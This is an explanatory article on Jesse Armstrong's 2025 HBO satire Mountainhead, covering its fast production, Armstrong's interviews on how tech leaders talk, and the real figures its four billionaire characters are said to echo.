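# Jesse Armstrong on tech billionaires, AI and power: the interviews around Mountainhead

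## The film and why it was made in six months

Jesse Armstrong is a British screenwriter best known for creating *Succession* (2018–2023), the HBO drama about a media mogul's children fighting over his company. Before that, he wrote comedy. According to Always Take Notes' *#218*, a podcast interview about his career, his breakthrough came in 2003 with *Peep Show*, a Channel 4 sitcom he created with Sam Bain. He went on to write for *The Thick of It*, a BBC satire of British politics, and shared an Oscar nomination for the film *In the Loop*. *Succession* won 19 Emmys. When it ended, Armstrong had directed nothing longer than a short film.

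*Mountainhead*, which premiered on HBO on 31 May 2025, is the first feature Jesse Armstrong has directed. It is a satire about four tech magnates who spend a weekend in a mansion while AI-made fake videos set off violence around the world. In more than a dozen interviews, Armstrong has discussed the sources of the characters' speech, the real people they resemble, and his worries about AI and the few men who control it.

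### The plot

The story depends on two technologies. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is a realistic fake video, image or sound recording made with AI, usually of a real person.

Venis (Cory Michael Smith), the richest man in the world, owns Traam, a social media platform with four billion users. Just before a weekend in Utah with three old friends, he releases new tools that let users make deepfakes almost indistinguishable from real footage. The host, Hugo (Jason Schwartzman), has named his house Mountainhead after Ayn Rand's novel *The Fountainhead*. He owns a meditation app and is worth only about half a billion dollars, so the others call him Souper, short for "soup kitchen". Randall (Steve Carell), the eldest, was an early investor in Traam and has just learned that his cancer is incurable. Jeff (Ramy Youssef) owns Bilter, an AI company whose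 software can tell real footage from fake.

The news on their phones gets worse all day. Traam's users make fake videos of their enemies committing rapes or desecrating holy places. Ethnic fighting breaks out in India and Armenia, someone assassinates the mayor of Paris, markets crash and governments start to fall. Venis could withdraw the tools, but that would cost him billions, so he wants to buy Bilter and use it to filter out the fakes. Jeff won't sell. He doubts Venis, and Bilter's share price rises with each new disaster, until Jeff is worth more than Randall, who takes it badly.

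Venis refuses the US president's request, made by phone, to rein in Traam. He, Randall and Souper then begin to talk about taking over governments, first a couple of failing states and then the United States. Jeff privately proposes to Randall that they push Venis out of Traam and accept the safeguards Washington wants. Randall hopes that Venis's technology will one day let his mind outlive his body, so he tells the others about Jeff's proposal. The three then reason themselves into murdering Jeff. Two attempts fail, and after a chase they shut him in the sauna and prepare to burn him alive with gasoline. He saves himself by drafting a contract that signs Bilter over to Traam.

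Nobody apologises at breakfast, and the three have lost interest in their coups. Jeff tells Venis he will fight the contract, then agrees to do the deal properly if Randall stays out of it, and warns that he will try to force Venis out later. Venis finds this exciting. The deal finally makes Souper a billionaire. The film ends without showing what happens to the world outside. Soap Central's *I tried to entertain the different possibilities* quotes Armstrong telling IndieWire's *Filmmaker Toolkit* podcast that he had considered other outcomes for the sauna scene but kept his original one because he wanted the tone of "an accommodation being made".

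### The interviews

Most of the interviews date from the ten days before the broadcast. Armstrong spoke to Variety at the world premiere in New York on 22 May 2025, and LXE ShowBiz's *Jesse Armstrong Says It Was a ‘Little Bit Scary’ Making ‘Mountainhead’* (2025) reproduces the report. At about the same time he talked to Michelle Goldberg of the New York Times, whose column is on Portside as *HBO’s ‘Mountainhead,’ From the Creator of ‘Succession,’ a Delicious Satire*. The BBC's *Why Succession creator Jesse Armstrong is writing about rich people again* covers his appearance at the Hay Festival. In TIME's *The Real Life Tech Execs That Inspired Jesse Armstrong’s Mountainhead*, Chow asked him about the models for his characters. celebsover50's *Jesse Armstrong Finds Sympathy for ‘Rich Assholes’ in Mountainhead* reproduces a magazine interview about his sympathy for tech leaders, also from just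 before the broadcast.

Three more interviews came out on 30 May: *'Succession' creator's new moguls are tech gods gazing down from 'Mountainhead'* (2025), done for NPR's *Morning Edition* and carried by Michigan Public; Spencer's (2025) *Mountainhead*, for Sky News; and Pickard's (2025) *Peak TV*, for the trade magazine Drama Quarterly, which is the fullest on the production. The Ringer's *The Cringe, Chaotic, and Current World of HBO’s ‘Mountainhead’* (2025), a feature with quotes from Armstrong and three of his actors, followed on the day of the broadcast.

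Motion Picture Association's *Peak Performance*, an undated interview from around the film's release, is mostly about directing. Hypebeast's *Welcome to 'Mountainhead'* is from June 2025. Offline with Jon Favreau's *Succession's Creator Takes on the Tech Billionaires*, an hour-long podcast, aired around the time Elon Musk and Donald Trump fell out. The *Always Take Notes* episode is from August. Broadcast's *Succession, The Thick of It and Mountainhead creator on AI, disliking Trump* is the latest, from June 2026, when Armstrong spoke at the Banff television festival in Canada.

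### From idea to broadcast

Armstrong got the idea in November 2024, according to Goldberg's column in Portside. By then he had been reading about Silicon Valley for about a year, since reviewing a book on the crypto fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. He tried the story out on four writers from *Succession* and, as he recalled to Pickard, told them, "Please don't bullshit me if you think it's gonna be a disaster."

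Armstrong pitched the film to Casey Bloys, the head of HBO, in December, and Bloys agreed at once. The Motion Picture Association article dates the pitch to January, but that is probably a mistake, because Armstrong said December at Hay and the crew were at work too early for a January pitch. In *Summit to think about*, a second article for Drama Quarterly (Pickard, 2025), the cinematographer Marcel Zyskind says Armstrong called him just before Christmas and he started looking at houses just after New Year.

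Armstrong wrote the script in January and February, at first in the backs of vans between houses in Utah and Canada. He then went home to London to write while the others kept looking. When the press announced the project in mid-January, TheWrap's *‘Succession’ Creator Jesse Armstrong Sets Financial Crisis HBO Movie as Next Project* described a film about four friends who meet during an international financial crisis, with the script still unfinished. Deccan Herald (2025) expected production to start "later this year", and it started in March. Casting took three weeks, and Smith and Youssef signed on before they could read a complete script.

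Armstrong said the shoot lasted 22 days. Goldberg gives five weeks, as does a Salt Lake Tribune story carried by KEYT, *How the ‘billionaire lifestyle’ at a Park City, Utah, mansion*. These figures agree, because Armstrong counted only filming days, while the five weeks include weekends. Hypebeast reports that the film was "shot and edited" in about five weeks, which is too short because editing continued for at least a month after filming ended.

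The best account of that work is TheWrap's *How HBO’s ‘Mountainhead’ Pulled Off One of the Tightest Edit Turnarounds*, an interview with the editors, Bill Henry and Mark Davies. The production's code name, on every call sheet, was "Espresso". Henry worked in Utah, near the set, and Davies in London, and they edited scenes within days of filming. Every Saturday, when there was no filming, they went through the week's cuts over Zoom, and Armstrong sent back notes while he was still shooting. Editors don't usually show a director anything until the shoot is over. Their first assembly ran to two and three-quarter hours. Everyone wanted a film of under two hours, so they removed scenes, including a funny one with Smith and Youssef in a hot tub. The finished film lasts 109 minutes.

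Filming ended in the second week of April, and less than four weeks later a few people outside the production could watch a work in progress. TheWrap describes the film as "cast, filmed and cut all in less than two months". That is roughly right for the time from the first day of shooting to those early screeners, but it cannot also include the three weeks of casting or the final changes in May.

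The sources also disagree slightly about when the work stopped. Henry and Davies had a locked picture 16 days before the broadcast, and Pickard, writing on 30 May, also said that picture and sound had been locked a fortnight before. But at Hay, Armstrong said the editing had finished only about a week earlier. The editors were still expecting notes from HBO after the lock, which may account for the extra week. The film was ready by the premiere on 22 May. "Six months" is therefore a fair description of the time from pitch to broadcast, and Spencer is right that the writing, shooting and editing took less.

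### Why he hurried

HBO did not force the pace on him. Bloys would have let him go more slowly, Armstrong told Pickard.

The reason Armstrong gives most often is that he wanted to write the film in the same state of mind in which people would watch it. At Hay, the BBC reported, he connected this with AI in particular, because people's anxieties about it feel very present and change quickly. He told Pickard that in the culture he lives in, a year or 18 months ago already feels remote. Youssef remembers a slightly different argument. He told The Ringer that Armstrong had said the technology was growing so fast that they should talk about it while it was still the most nascent it would ever be. In that version, the danger was that real AI would overtake the film, whatever the audience's mood.

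Armstrong was also nervous, because *Succession* was hard to follow and he had never directed a feature. He told Variety at the premiere, in a report that LXE ShowBiz copied, that he would rather run at the next project than spend five years stewing on his "second album". He thought it better to jump in than to sit around watching tutorials on directing, and he asked HBO for a smaller budget so that a first film would feel less oppressive. These personal motives seem to have mattered about as much as the topical ones. Directing the script himself also saved time, because he knew the tone he wanted and didn't have to explain it to someone else.

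His editors also point to the Emmys. The last day to qualify for that year's awards was Saturday 31 May, and Davies told TheWrap that the film's creators wanted to make the date, so the editors treated it as a hard deadline. In a hostile review, TVLine called the film "rushed and half-baked" and suspected that the deadline had mattered more than the quality. The deadline explains why the film came out that day, but it doesn't explain as well why Armstrong started in December without a script, when he could have taken another year and entered the next round.

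### How they managed it

Much of the saving came from the story's design, which has four men talking in one house over one night. Armstrong thought of it as close to a play. The house, in a gated neighbourhood near Park City, had 21,000 square feet, a bowling alley, a basketball court and a staircase several storeys high. Armstrong rewrote scenes to use what he found there. A few scenes needed other locations, including the Snowbird ski resort, where filming took some days.

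He also hired people who knew how he worked. The camera operators, script supervisor, sound department and first assistant director had all worked on *Succession*. He borrowed that show's method, using two mostly handheld cameras and loose positions for the actors. Zyskind, who was new to the group, told Pickard that they shot whole scenes of eight or ten pages in four to six hours, as near to story order as they could. The actors had to arrive knowing long speeches by heart because there was little time for extra takes. They often finished early and used the time to rehearse for the next day.

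Money was tight as well as time. The production designer, Stephen Carter, heard at one point that he would have no construction team, which almost every film has. He got one only after what he called "a few hot texts". Towards the end the real snow was melting, and his crew laid snow blankets over what was essentially a building site.

### "Nowness" and how long it lasts

Armstrong told Goldberg he wanted "a feeling of nowness", and she thought he had achieved it. He wrote the script while real tech magnates were gathering around Trump's second inauguration. He shot the film during the busiest months of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US cost-cutting effort that Musk led in early 2025.

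That closeness also made the film date quickly. On 11 July, six weeks after the broadcast, *Ethics on Film* (2025), from Carnegie Council, a nonprofit that works on ethics in international affairs, said the film "oddly already feels dated". It compared the film to a documentary from the early days of Trump's second term, and pointed out that since then there had been wars, new laws and a deployment of Marines to Los Angeles. The same article judged Traam and Bilter to be a few steps ahead of the AI of the day, so the part that Armstrong had most feared would go stale was holding up better than the political background. The Metropolitan Review's *Model Collapse* describes a problem that a faster schedule would not have fixed, which is that people in power now play themselves on live television without waiting for a writer to portray them.

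Armstrong had more or less accepted that the film might date. He told Pickard he hoped it would "still be watchable in a few years", but he mainly wanted it to come out in the same short period in which he wrote it. He was unsure how that period would look later. In June 2025 he told Hypebeast that he wondered whether populists like Trump were the start of a long run or an anomaly, and that people are probably wrong about which part of history they are living through.

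## How Armstrong learned to write the way tech leaders talk

### Books, then podcasts

Armstrong started by reviewing Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* for the Times Literary Supplement in 2023, after *Succession* had ended. He wasn't looking for a film at the time. The book is a portrait of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a New York jury convicted of fraud that November. In an excerpt from the review on the bookseller Mondadori Store's site, Armstrong calls Lewis "a world-class noticer" and praises the human details in a complicated global story.

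One of those details, or something very like it, appears in *Mountainhead*. According to Prospect, Lewis shows Bankman-Fried as a man who accepted no received opinion on trust, not even that Shakespeare was great, and worked out all his views "from first principles". The men in the film shout that phrase at each other.

Armstrong kept reading, and told Goldberg, in the column on Portside, that he had read widely about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel. He also began listening to podcasts. Goldberg names Lex Fridman's, which consists of very long one-to-one conversations, and *All-In*, a talk show hosted by tech investors, including David Sacks, who was by then the White House's "crypto czar". Armstrong told The Atlantic that he had also watched interviews with tech leaders on YouTube, and he mentioned TED talks to Spencer.

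At the Hay Festival, the BBC reported, Armstrong said he had listened to Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman but also to "mid-level people and even lower level", because the industry is "an ecosphere". This probably helped him write invented characters without imitating a particular person, because when a junior product manager talks like the founder, that way of talking belongs to the whole industry.

Armstrong told Spencer that he had meant to write other things first, but *Mountainhead* "snuck up" on him. *Succession* had touched on the tech world through Lukas Matsson, the streaming boss who tries to buy the family's company, but Armstrong hadn't planned to go back to it. He told Pickard that he couldn't get tech leaders' tone of voice out of his head, and that the story came from looking for "a good receptacle" for it.

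### What he heard

Armstrong started with vocabulary. He told the Hay audience that he loves getting it right because it "opens the door", since he can write people once he can hear them talking. He told The Atlantic that he had spent long enough "swimming in the culture and language of these people" to have a good voice in his head.

Armstrong also described the manner that went with the vocabulary, which he called the "tech voice" in the interview on celebsover50. He heard in it both "supreme confidence in their analytical abilities" and arrogance. In the NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, he said that confidence is probably a good quality, that people need some of it to get through life, and that arrogance is its extreme version. He left viewers to decide where each of the four men falls between the two, but said that the film may show the point at which confidence becomes arrogance.

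Armstrong told Goldberg that tech leaders think "their philosophical approach can solve any problem", which he finds both amusing and scary. Goldberg hears something similar in the podcasts, a blithe assumption that the rules of computer coding apply easily to human society. Armstrong accepts that these people know more than the rest of us about the technology they build. His characters seem to go wrong when they bring the same certainty to politics, medicine and the question of whether to kill a friend.

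Armstrong told Pickard that at first he heard only one voice, with "tremendous confidence and clarity of philosophical approach". It became four voices as he thought about different kinds of tech people and set them against each other. By then he was trying to let the characters speak freely, without imposing his own opinions on them. On good days the writing felt like "just transcribing", though he added that he was obviously the one holding the pen.

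### Three pieces of the film's jargon

Armstrong used some real slang in the film and made up some of his own. *From ‘chunky numbers’ to ‘Decel’* (MacLellan, 2025), a glossary in Fortune, helps tell the two apart.

Tech leaders really do talk about "first principles", which means reasoning from the basic facts of a problem instead of relying on custom or on how others have done it. MacLellan quotes Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who says that a first-principles thinker keeps asking whether there is another way to do a thing instead of blindly following directions. This can be very useful in engineering. In the film, the men shout "First principles!" when they want to reopen a plan, and since custom no longer counts, the plan can be anything. Berman (2025), in *With Mountainhead, the Creator of Succession Targets a Group That's Beyond Satire*, a review for TIME, links the phrase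 to Musk and to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. She also reports that Armstrong had implied, in another interview, that dehumanisation is built into this way of thinking. An early exchange in the film suggests that someone who takes nothing for granted has to be persuaded to care about strangers, and that Randall hasn't been. Venis asks him whether he believes in other people, eight billion of them, "as real as us", and Randall laughs and says, "Well, obviously not."

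Armstrong invented the phrase "coup out the U.S.", but its grammar follows real tech speech. When the president annoys him, Venis asks the others whether they should "get upstream", leverage their hardware, software and data, scale up and "coup out" the country. The other verbs come from ordinary business talk, where getting upstream means acting nearer the source of a problem and scaling up means growing fast. MacLellan points out that tech people like to make verbs out of phrases, citing "same-page it" from the film, which means getting everyone to agree. Venis similarly turns "coup" into a verb, which makes overthrowing a government sound like a software release. Randall proposes his own version, "a rolling swap-out to crypto network states", which borrows a real idea. Some crypto enthusiasts want online communities to acquire land, run themselves on digital money and seek recognition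 as countries.

"Disrupting the blood" means murdering someone. Nobody in Silicon Valley says it, but MacLellan calls it plausible, because "disrupt" has been the industry's favourite word for what a new company does to an old one. The joke works only if the audience knows that the word is normally a boast.

The film also uses "decel", a real insult for anyone who wants to slow technology down. The opposite is an accelerationist, who wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. "P(doom)" is also a real term for the speaker's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy or wreck human society. The evidence for some other entries is weaker. For instance, the characters call large sums "chunky", but MacLellan's only real-life example is a journalist's description of Musk's offer to buy OpenAI, which doesn't show that tech leaders use the word that way.

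The actors had to speak all this at short notice. Jason Schwartzman, who plays Souper, found it hard to become fluent, and told Armstrong that the cast would need "a glossary or a dictionary" if he wanted them to add their own lines. He compared it to shooting a film in French and then having to improvise in Italian.

### "Scrape them back"

At Hay, Armstrong jokingly justified this borrowing by saying that AI companies seemed to be "scraping so much of our hard work to train their models", so "I thought I would scrape them back".

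Scraping means collecting material from the internet automatically and in bulk. Companies that build generative AI need enormous amounts of text. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its internal settings are adjusted each time to improve its predictions. After training on enough books, articles and scripts, it can produce new text in a similar style. Many writers object that the companies took their work without asking or paying, and that the products may compete with them for jobs.

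Armstrong's joke reverses this. Tech leaders have put thousands of hours of their own speech online, and he used its style for free in a commercial film that mocks them. The comparison is loose, because he listened as any member of the public could and made one film, whereas an AI company copies whole works on a scale no reader could match. But AI companies often defend training by comparing it to a person learning from reading, and anyone who accepts that defence has little reason to object to what Armstrong did.

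### What podcasts can't show

The weakness of this method is that tech leaders go on podcasts partly to help their businesses. Armstrong knows this, and told Pickard that tech people are on them "the whole time", discussing their work and "promoting their business interests". A founder talking to a friendly host is also speaking to investors, possible recruits and perhaps regulators. *Mountainhead* is about what such men say when none of those people can hear. Armstrong has them talk much as they do in public, but more rudely and with less restraint. That is a reasonable guess for a writer of fiction, but the podcasts can't confirm it.

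The choice of shows adds to the problem, because neither Fridman's podcast nor *All-In* puts much pressure on a guest. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Idiot* (2025) describes Fridman's style as "expansive, compelling, anti-journalistic", and the hosts of *All-In* belong to the industry themselves. But a long, sympathetic interview sometimes gets guests to say things they wouldn't say at a press conference. At the end of a conversation in November 2023, Fridman asked Musk about his inner life. Musk was briefly taken aback, then said, "My mind is a storm," and added that most people wouldn't want to be him. He may have been performing, but the answer did little to promote him.

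Books written with close access are a partial remedy. Lewis spent months around Bankman-Fried. According to a post on Substack, Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk also draws on months of interviews and unusually direct access. The post also says that Musk first praised the book as "95% accurate", then turned on it when it came out. It isn't clear whether Armstrong used Vance's book.

Podcasts are poor evidence of how a company treats its staff or what its owner says to a president. They are much better evidence of how powerful people explain themselves, because a guest can spend three hours promoting himself. Armstrong has said he needs to know how such people explain themselves most of all. He told Broadcast in June 2026 that to write Logan Roy, the father in *Succession*, he had to be able to believe what Roy believes, including Roy's "moral sense of himself in the world".

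### Are tech leaders beyond satire?

Berman, who reviewed the film, enjoyed the dialogue and the cast but thought Armstrong had chosen a group that is "virtually immune to satire". The media dynasties he mocked in *Succession* kept up appearances, so a writer could show what lay behind them. She argued that tech leaders in the DOGE era have "no masks of civility left to tear off" and announce their strangest ideas themselves. She would rather see Armstrong satirize people who aren't "already in the habit of telling on themselves".

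The objection was already familiar from Offline with Jon Favreau, where Armstrong appeared twelve days after the broadcast to discuss, according to the episode description, how hard it is to satirise people who are already parodies of themselves. He had in effect given one answer before the film came out, when he told Spencer that people who lack self-knowledge are good for comedy and that with more self-reflection they wouldn't be "such amenable targets". On this view, the men can say outrageous things openly without spoiling the satire, because the comedy comes from their not hearing how they sound.

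That is a fair reply to the claim that satire needs a secret to expose. A satirist can also take an argument that people make in public and follow it further than they would. Tech investors praise first principles on podcasts, and the film's characters apply them to killing a colleague in a sauna. Berman herself credits the film with letting viewers notice for themselves that Jeff keeps berating Venis about the deaths, although he could stop them by sharing his own software.

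Her other complaint, that the characters are a little flat, is harder to answer. They seemed to her like something Armstrong had put together from alarming news stories and bad tweets, and she saw no more insight in them than a person who spends too much time online would have. She partly blamed the film's length, since *Succession* had more than three seasons to make its characters' worst decisions understandable and *Mountainhead* has under two hours. But Armstrong's research may have contributed too. If a writer learns about people mainly from what they say in public, viewers who have heard the same things will recognise everything and may learn little.

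Armstrong's remarks to Broadcast a year later read almost like a response, though he didn't mention Berman. He said that nobody close to the industry would watch the film and think "he knows tech inside out". The research should be solid, but the insight he hoped to offer, "if any", was about people and how they think. He didn't want to give audiences his views on elections or AI companies, because he would be just another person who had read the paper and was offering "a sort of messed-up version of that news". So he and Berman want the same thing from a satire. They may disagree about whether he managed it, though his "if any" suggests he wasn't certain either.

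In the same interview he cited George Orwell's remark about starting from a lie he wants to expose, and said that his own impulse is sometimes to get at the truth of something that seems "obfuscated or fake". That impulse doesn't fit tech leaders well if Berman is right that they hide so little. The best case for the film is probably that their confidence is fake, since the four men talk as though they could run the world but have given up on it by breakfast.

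Other filmmakers haven't been put off. *Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) counted four films about tech leaders due in the last months of 2026, including *Artificial*, a drama about the turmoil inside OpenAI, and a documentary about Musk. Altman told CNBC that *Artificial* "looks like an awful movie", though he said he supported people's creativity (Sottile, 2026, *Hollywood turns on big tech*). These films don't really test Berman's claim, because a drama or documentary can tell viewers things they didn't know, while satire depends much more on what they already know.

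### No AI in the writing

Broadcast also asked Armstrong whether he would use AI in his own work, and he said no. Earlier that week at Banff he had seen a panel of well-known showrunners who, as he put it, "curdled" at the idea.

At Hay he had objected to what AI companies take from writers, but this time his reason was what using AI does to the writer. He didn't claim that AI writes badly. If people were robots, he said, they might be able to bring AI into their work "without it frying our creative impulses". He compared a non-human element in a human writer's work to a grain of road salt that melts the ice around it. Just knowing that some of the work came from elsewhere would destroy his engagement with the rest. He was describing how he works, so the experience of writers who use AI happily wouldn't refute it.

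He applies the rule to research as well, even to a reading list. He said he wouldn't want to base a show on an AI's list, and would accept one only in addition to the list he had compiled himself.

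## The four characters and the real people they echo

### What Armstrong confirms

Armstrong began with the four men's places in the group, then used his research to fill out the characters. He told Chow that he built the story on four types: the father (Randall), the dynamo (Venis), the usurper (Jeff) and the hanger-on (Souper). He called them "Frankenstein monsters with limbs sewn together", and none is a portrait of one person.

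He used the image again with the Motion Picture Association to describe the characters' business histories and emotional relationships. A character could therefore have one man's company and another man's friendships, and a viewer who recognises the company may wrongly assume that everything else comes from the same person.

Armstrong told Spencer that people would see some Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman in the film, but he spread them across all four characters and denied that there were any "direct map-ons". He also mentioned "bits of Andreessen and David Sacks and some of those philosopher types" to Chow. The link to Thiel is less certain, because Chow and Michelle Goldberg both report that Armstrong read about him, but neither quotes Armstrong saying his name.

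Armstrong declined to tell Chow which people had inspired which characters. He conceded that some of the guesses were in the right area and thought that "all of those people" had featured in his research, a group that presumably includes Thiel. But a writer can read about someone without basing a character on him, and Armstrong has never said which traits he took from whom.

Every pairing of a character with one real person comes from journalists, and they often disagree. Randall reminds Chow of Sam Bankman-Fried, while Carnegie Council suggests that Jeff may be based on him. The site celebsover50 compares Randall with Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who is determined not to die, but Kalder (2025), in a review for UnHerd, compares Johnson with Souper. *‘Succession’ Creator Goes After Tech Oligarchs in Delicious Satire, ‘Mountainhead’*, an Associated Press review on KQED, probably describes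 the effect best in saying that none of the four seems to have a direct counterpart, yet all are immediately recognisable.

### Venis, the dynamo

Venis makes most reviewers think first of Musk. He is the richest man in the world, as Musk was when the film came out. Chow adds that both men are obsessed with space and want to spend their fortunes on enormous data centres for "anti-woke" AI. Few other people share all of these traits, so the resemblance is close on these points.

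Chow also compares Venis and Musk as fathers, because Venis uses his small child as a prop when upset. This comparison has less support, since Chow mentions no similar incident from Musk's life. Paste's *In Mountainhead, Jesse Armstrong Asks If We Can Ever Truly Relate* describes Venis asking the nanny whether the child, who can't walk yet, understands that he can make a counter-offer about his nap time. Paste found the line funny but thought it made Venis less believable as a person.

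Armstrong has set one limit on the Musk comparison. At a press roundtable reported in ThePrint's *I'm interested in writing about power* (2025), he said that the billionaires in his film "are actually outside government", so DOGE wasn't part of it. Venis refuses to help a president, whereas Musk's most conspicuous activity during the shoot was working for one.

Venis echoes Altman in how he defends new technology. According to Chow, Altman has said that OpenAI needs to release its tools as fast as possible to show the public how powerful they are. Venis similarly tells his friends that people must adapt to the new technology and should look at all the cool art. Kalder reports that he also argues that when the first cinema audiences thought a filmed train was about to hit them, nobody concluded that people should stop making films.

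The match between Venis and Altman is loose, and a little unfair to Altman. A company can reasonably release a product early if it wants to learn what goes wrong and is willing to act on it. But Venis's advisers have warned him that the tools will cause violence, as Berman points out, and he leaves them running after the killing starts. Altman's position, as Chow summarizes it, would not justify leaving them running.

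The comparison with Zuckerberg draws on Amnesty International's accusation that Meta, which owns Facebook, "substantially contributed" to human rights violations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Chow pairs this with Venis's complaint that the United Nations is after him "for starting a race war". Of all the proposed models for Venis, Zuckerberg offers the closest parallel to the film's central event, in which ethnic violence spreads through a platform whose owner puts growth first. The worst violence against the Rohingya took place in 2017, years before users could make fakes like Traam's. This arguably makes the film more plausible, since a social network could contribute to atrocities without such fakes.

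### Randall, the father

Randall is the group's mentor and Venis's first investor. The Motion Picture Association says he made his fortune in defence and weaponry. He quotes philosophers constantly and won't accept that he is dying. Berman writes that when Randall's oncologist suggests the right treatment could give him another five to 15 years, Randall insults the man's intelligence and leaves him on an airport tarmac.

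Chow, Berman, Carnegie Council and Kalder all connect Randall with Thiel. Chow cites Thiel's early investment in Facebook, his years of protesting against the "inevitability of death" and his hope for "super-duper medical treatments". Kalder adds that Randall's contacts in the military industry suggest either Thiel or Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, a data company that Thiel co-founded and that sells to armed forces. No other real person shares as many of Randall's traits, so this is probably the best single match in the film, but it has less support in Armstrong's quoted words than the matches with Musk or Andreessen.

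Thiel wants treatments that would keep his body going, while Randall has given up on his body and wants Venis to copy his mind onto a computer, which Venis says could happen in five years at best. Steve Carell, who plays Randall, gave celebsover50 a simpler explanation of the character that doesn't depend on any real person. He said people are naturally afraid of death, and Randall thinks he has found a way to cheat it, so he makes decisions "at the expense, basically, of the rest of the world".

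Chow compares Randall's politics with those of Andreessen, who has published manifestos about technology, because both are accelerationists. They want American companies to develop AI quickly, partly to keep China from controlling it and partly because they expect it to bring a new age of productivity, happiness and health. Randall's contempt for democracy reminded Chow more of Curtis Yarvin, a political writer whom Thiel has funded and promoted. Randall closely matches Andreessen on AI policy, and Armstrong did name Andreessen. But the comparison is unfair if it leads viewers to conclude that people who want faster AI don't care who dies, because Andreessen, as Chow describes him, argues that faster AI will make people healthier and happier.

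The comparison with Bankman-Fried is about how Randall justifies killing. Chow reports that Bankman-Fried once said he would risk killing everyone on earth for a 51% chance of creating a second earth. A 51% chance of two earths and a 49% chance of none gives an average of 1.02 earths, slightly more than the one we have, so someone who cares only about the average should take the bet, and should keep taking it with everything won so far at stake. After ten rounds the average has risen to about 1.22 earths, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 840.

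Like Bankman-Fried, Randall is willing to let a huge imagined gain outweigh real deaths. But Bankman-Fried was discussing a gamble in which he would die with everyone else if he lost, and he stated the odds. Randall bets other people's lives to save his own, without any estimate of the odds.

### Jeff, the usurper

Jeff is the hardest of the four to match, and the suggestions for him vary the most. Carnegie Council proposes Altman, Bankman-Fried or both. Chow compares him with the heads of three AI companies, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In Chow's account, they, like Jeff, speak about the dangers or the public benefits of AI but need someone else's money and computing power to build it, which in Jeff's case means Venis's.

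Each comparison rests on a different event. Altman started OpenAI as a nonprofit and later began restructuring it. Hassabis made a deal with Google in 2014 that barred the company from using his technology for military purposes. Chow writes that this clause has since disappeared and that Google sells AI developed under Hassabis to armed forces, including Israel's. Amodei left OpenAI because he worried that it was cutting back on safety, then founded Anthropic. He has called for government rules and warned about companies racing each other, but critics say that Anthropic also puts scale first and adds to the race.

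Hassabis seems the closest match for Jeff, because both are inventors who get resources from a bigger company and lose some control over what it does with their work. Jeff, however, first signs his company away to avoid being burned alive. Like Jeff, Amodei warns about an industry while competing in it.

Both comparisons are unfair when it comes to Jeff's worst behavior. He already has software that could stop the fakes, and he holds it back while people die and his share price rises. Chow describes nothing comparable by Hassabis or Amodei, who are criticized for helping to build something dangerous.

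Armstrong is more divided about that refusal than most reviewers. He said in the NPR interview on Michigan Public that in one respect Jeff is "the worst", because his cooperation could help stop the worst things that are happening. But Armstrong then asked whether Jeff trusts Venis. Jeff won't "just roll the dice" and hope that his friend will use the software for humanity's benefit. That is a serious reason to refuse, since Venis has just ignored his own advisers and the software would make him even more powerful.

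Jeff also has many less admirable reasons for refusing. Youssef told Hypebeast that his character is often "in the neighborhood of integrity" but is mainly concerned with his own well-being and net worth. The ending supports this view. According to The National (2025), Jeff drops all his moral objections when he agrees to the partnership with Venis, and his one condition, excluding Randall, is revenge. If he had refused mainly because he distrusted Venis, he would presumably have asked for some control over how Venis uses the software.

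### Souper, the hanger-on

Armstrong told Pickard that Souper is the "peripheral guy clinging on for dear life". Souper has $521 million, an app called Slowzo and a plan to turn it into something much larger with his friends' money.

Chow compares Souper to Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter and Square, who often goes on meditation retreats. This is Chow's weakest match. Chow himself says that plenty of tech leaders promote meditation, and Dorsey co-founded two very successful companies, so he has little in common with a man whose friends pity him. Nobody seems to have matched the rest of Souper's character to a real person either. His part in the story depends on his being poorer than the other three, as almost anyone would be.

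A place may be a better match for Souper than a person. The Ringer compares his project to Powder Mountain, a ski resort in Utah that the founders of Summit, an events company, bought for $40 million in 2013. They wanted it to be a centre of culture and "thought-leadership" that could host, among other things, peace and reconciliation talks. By 2023 the project was reportedly about $100 million in debt, and Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix, bought a controlling stake. Souper has also built a showpiece on a Utah mountain, hopes to host an "intellectual salon" there and needs a richer man's money. But there is no sign that Armstrong had the resort in mind.

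Souper's most absurd storyline, in which his friends decide to make him the ruler of Argentina, may also have a real source. Randall gets as far as arranging a video call with a power-broker there. In Review Online compares this with Bankman-Fried's idea of paying off the Bahamas' $9 billion national debt, though that idea didn't involve overthrowing a government.

### How three men reason their way to murder

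Armstrong explained the murder plot most fully in his IndieWire podcast interview, as quoted by Soap Central. He said he likes "taking things to their logical conclusion" and gave the example of Musk's approach at DOGE, which he called zero-basing. In a zero-based budget, managers start from nothing and have to justify every expense again. Armstrong then asked how anyone ends up taking HIV drugs away from children who will die without them, a reference to the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid. He answered that people convince themselves they are "following some perfectly logical process", which he finds terrifying.

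The other three men in the film don't assume that Jeff has a right to live, and they ask for reasons to keep him alive. In Review Online notes that Randall suggests killing him only as a placeholder for some better solution. The three then test the idea until it becomes their plan.

The Ringer quotes two steps of the argument. One man appeals to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He says that if they agree that the greatest happiness comes about in Jeff's absence, the question is "why wouldn't we?" Another man wants proof from first principles that Jeff's death would save "a net multiplicity of future lives". He means the trillions of people who might one day exist as uploaded minds, and who will miss their chance if Jeff gets in the way. Against that many lives, the life of one friend counts for almost nothing in the men's reasoning.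 Carnegie Council connects this with longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people in the distant future because there could be so many of them.

The argument fails on its own terms. With the words "if we agree", the men assume what they need to show. The numbers are just as weak, because they depend on Venis's guess about a technology that may be impossible and, as In Review Online points out, on Randall's wish to go on living. A careful utilitarian would also count the chance that the men are wrong and ask whether buying Jeff out might work as well.

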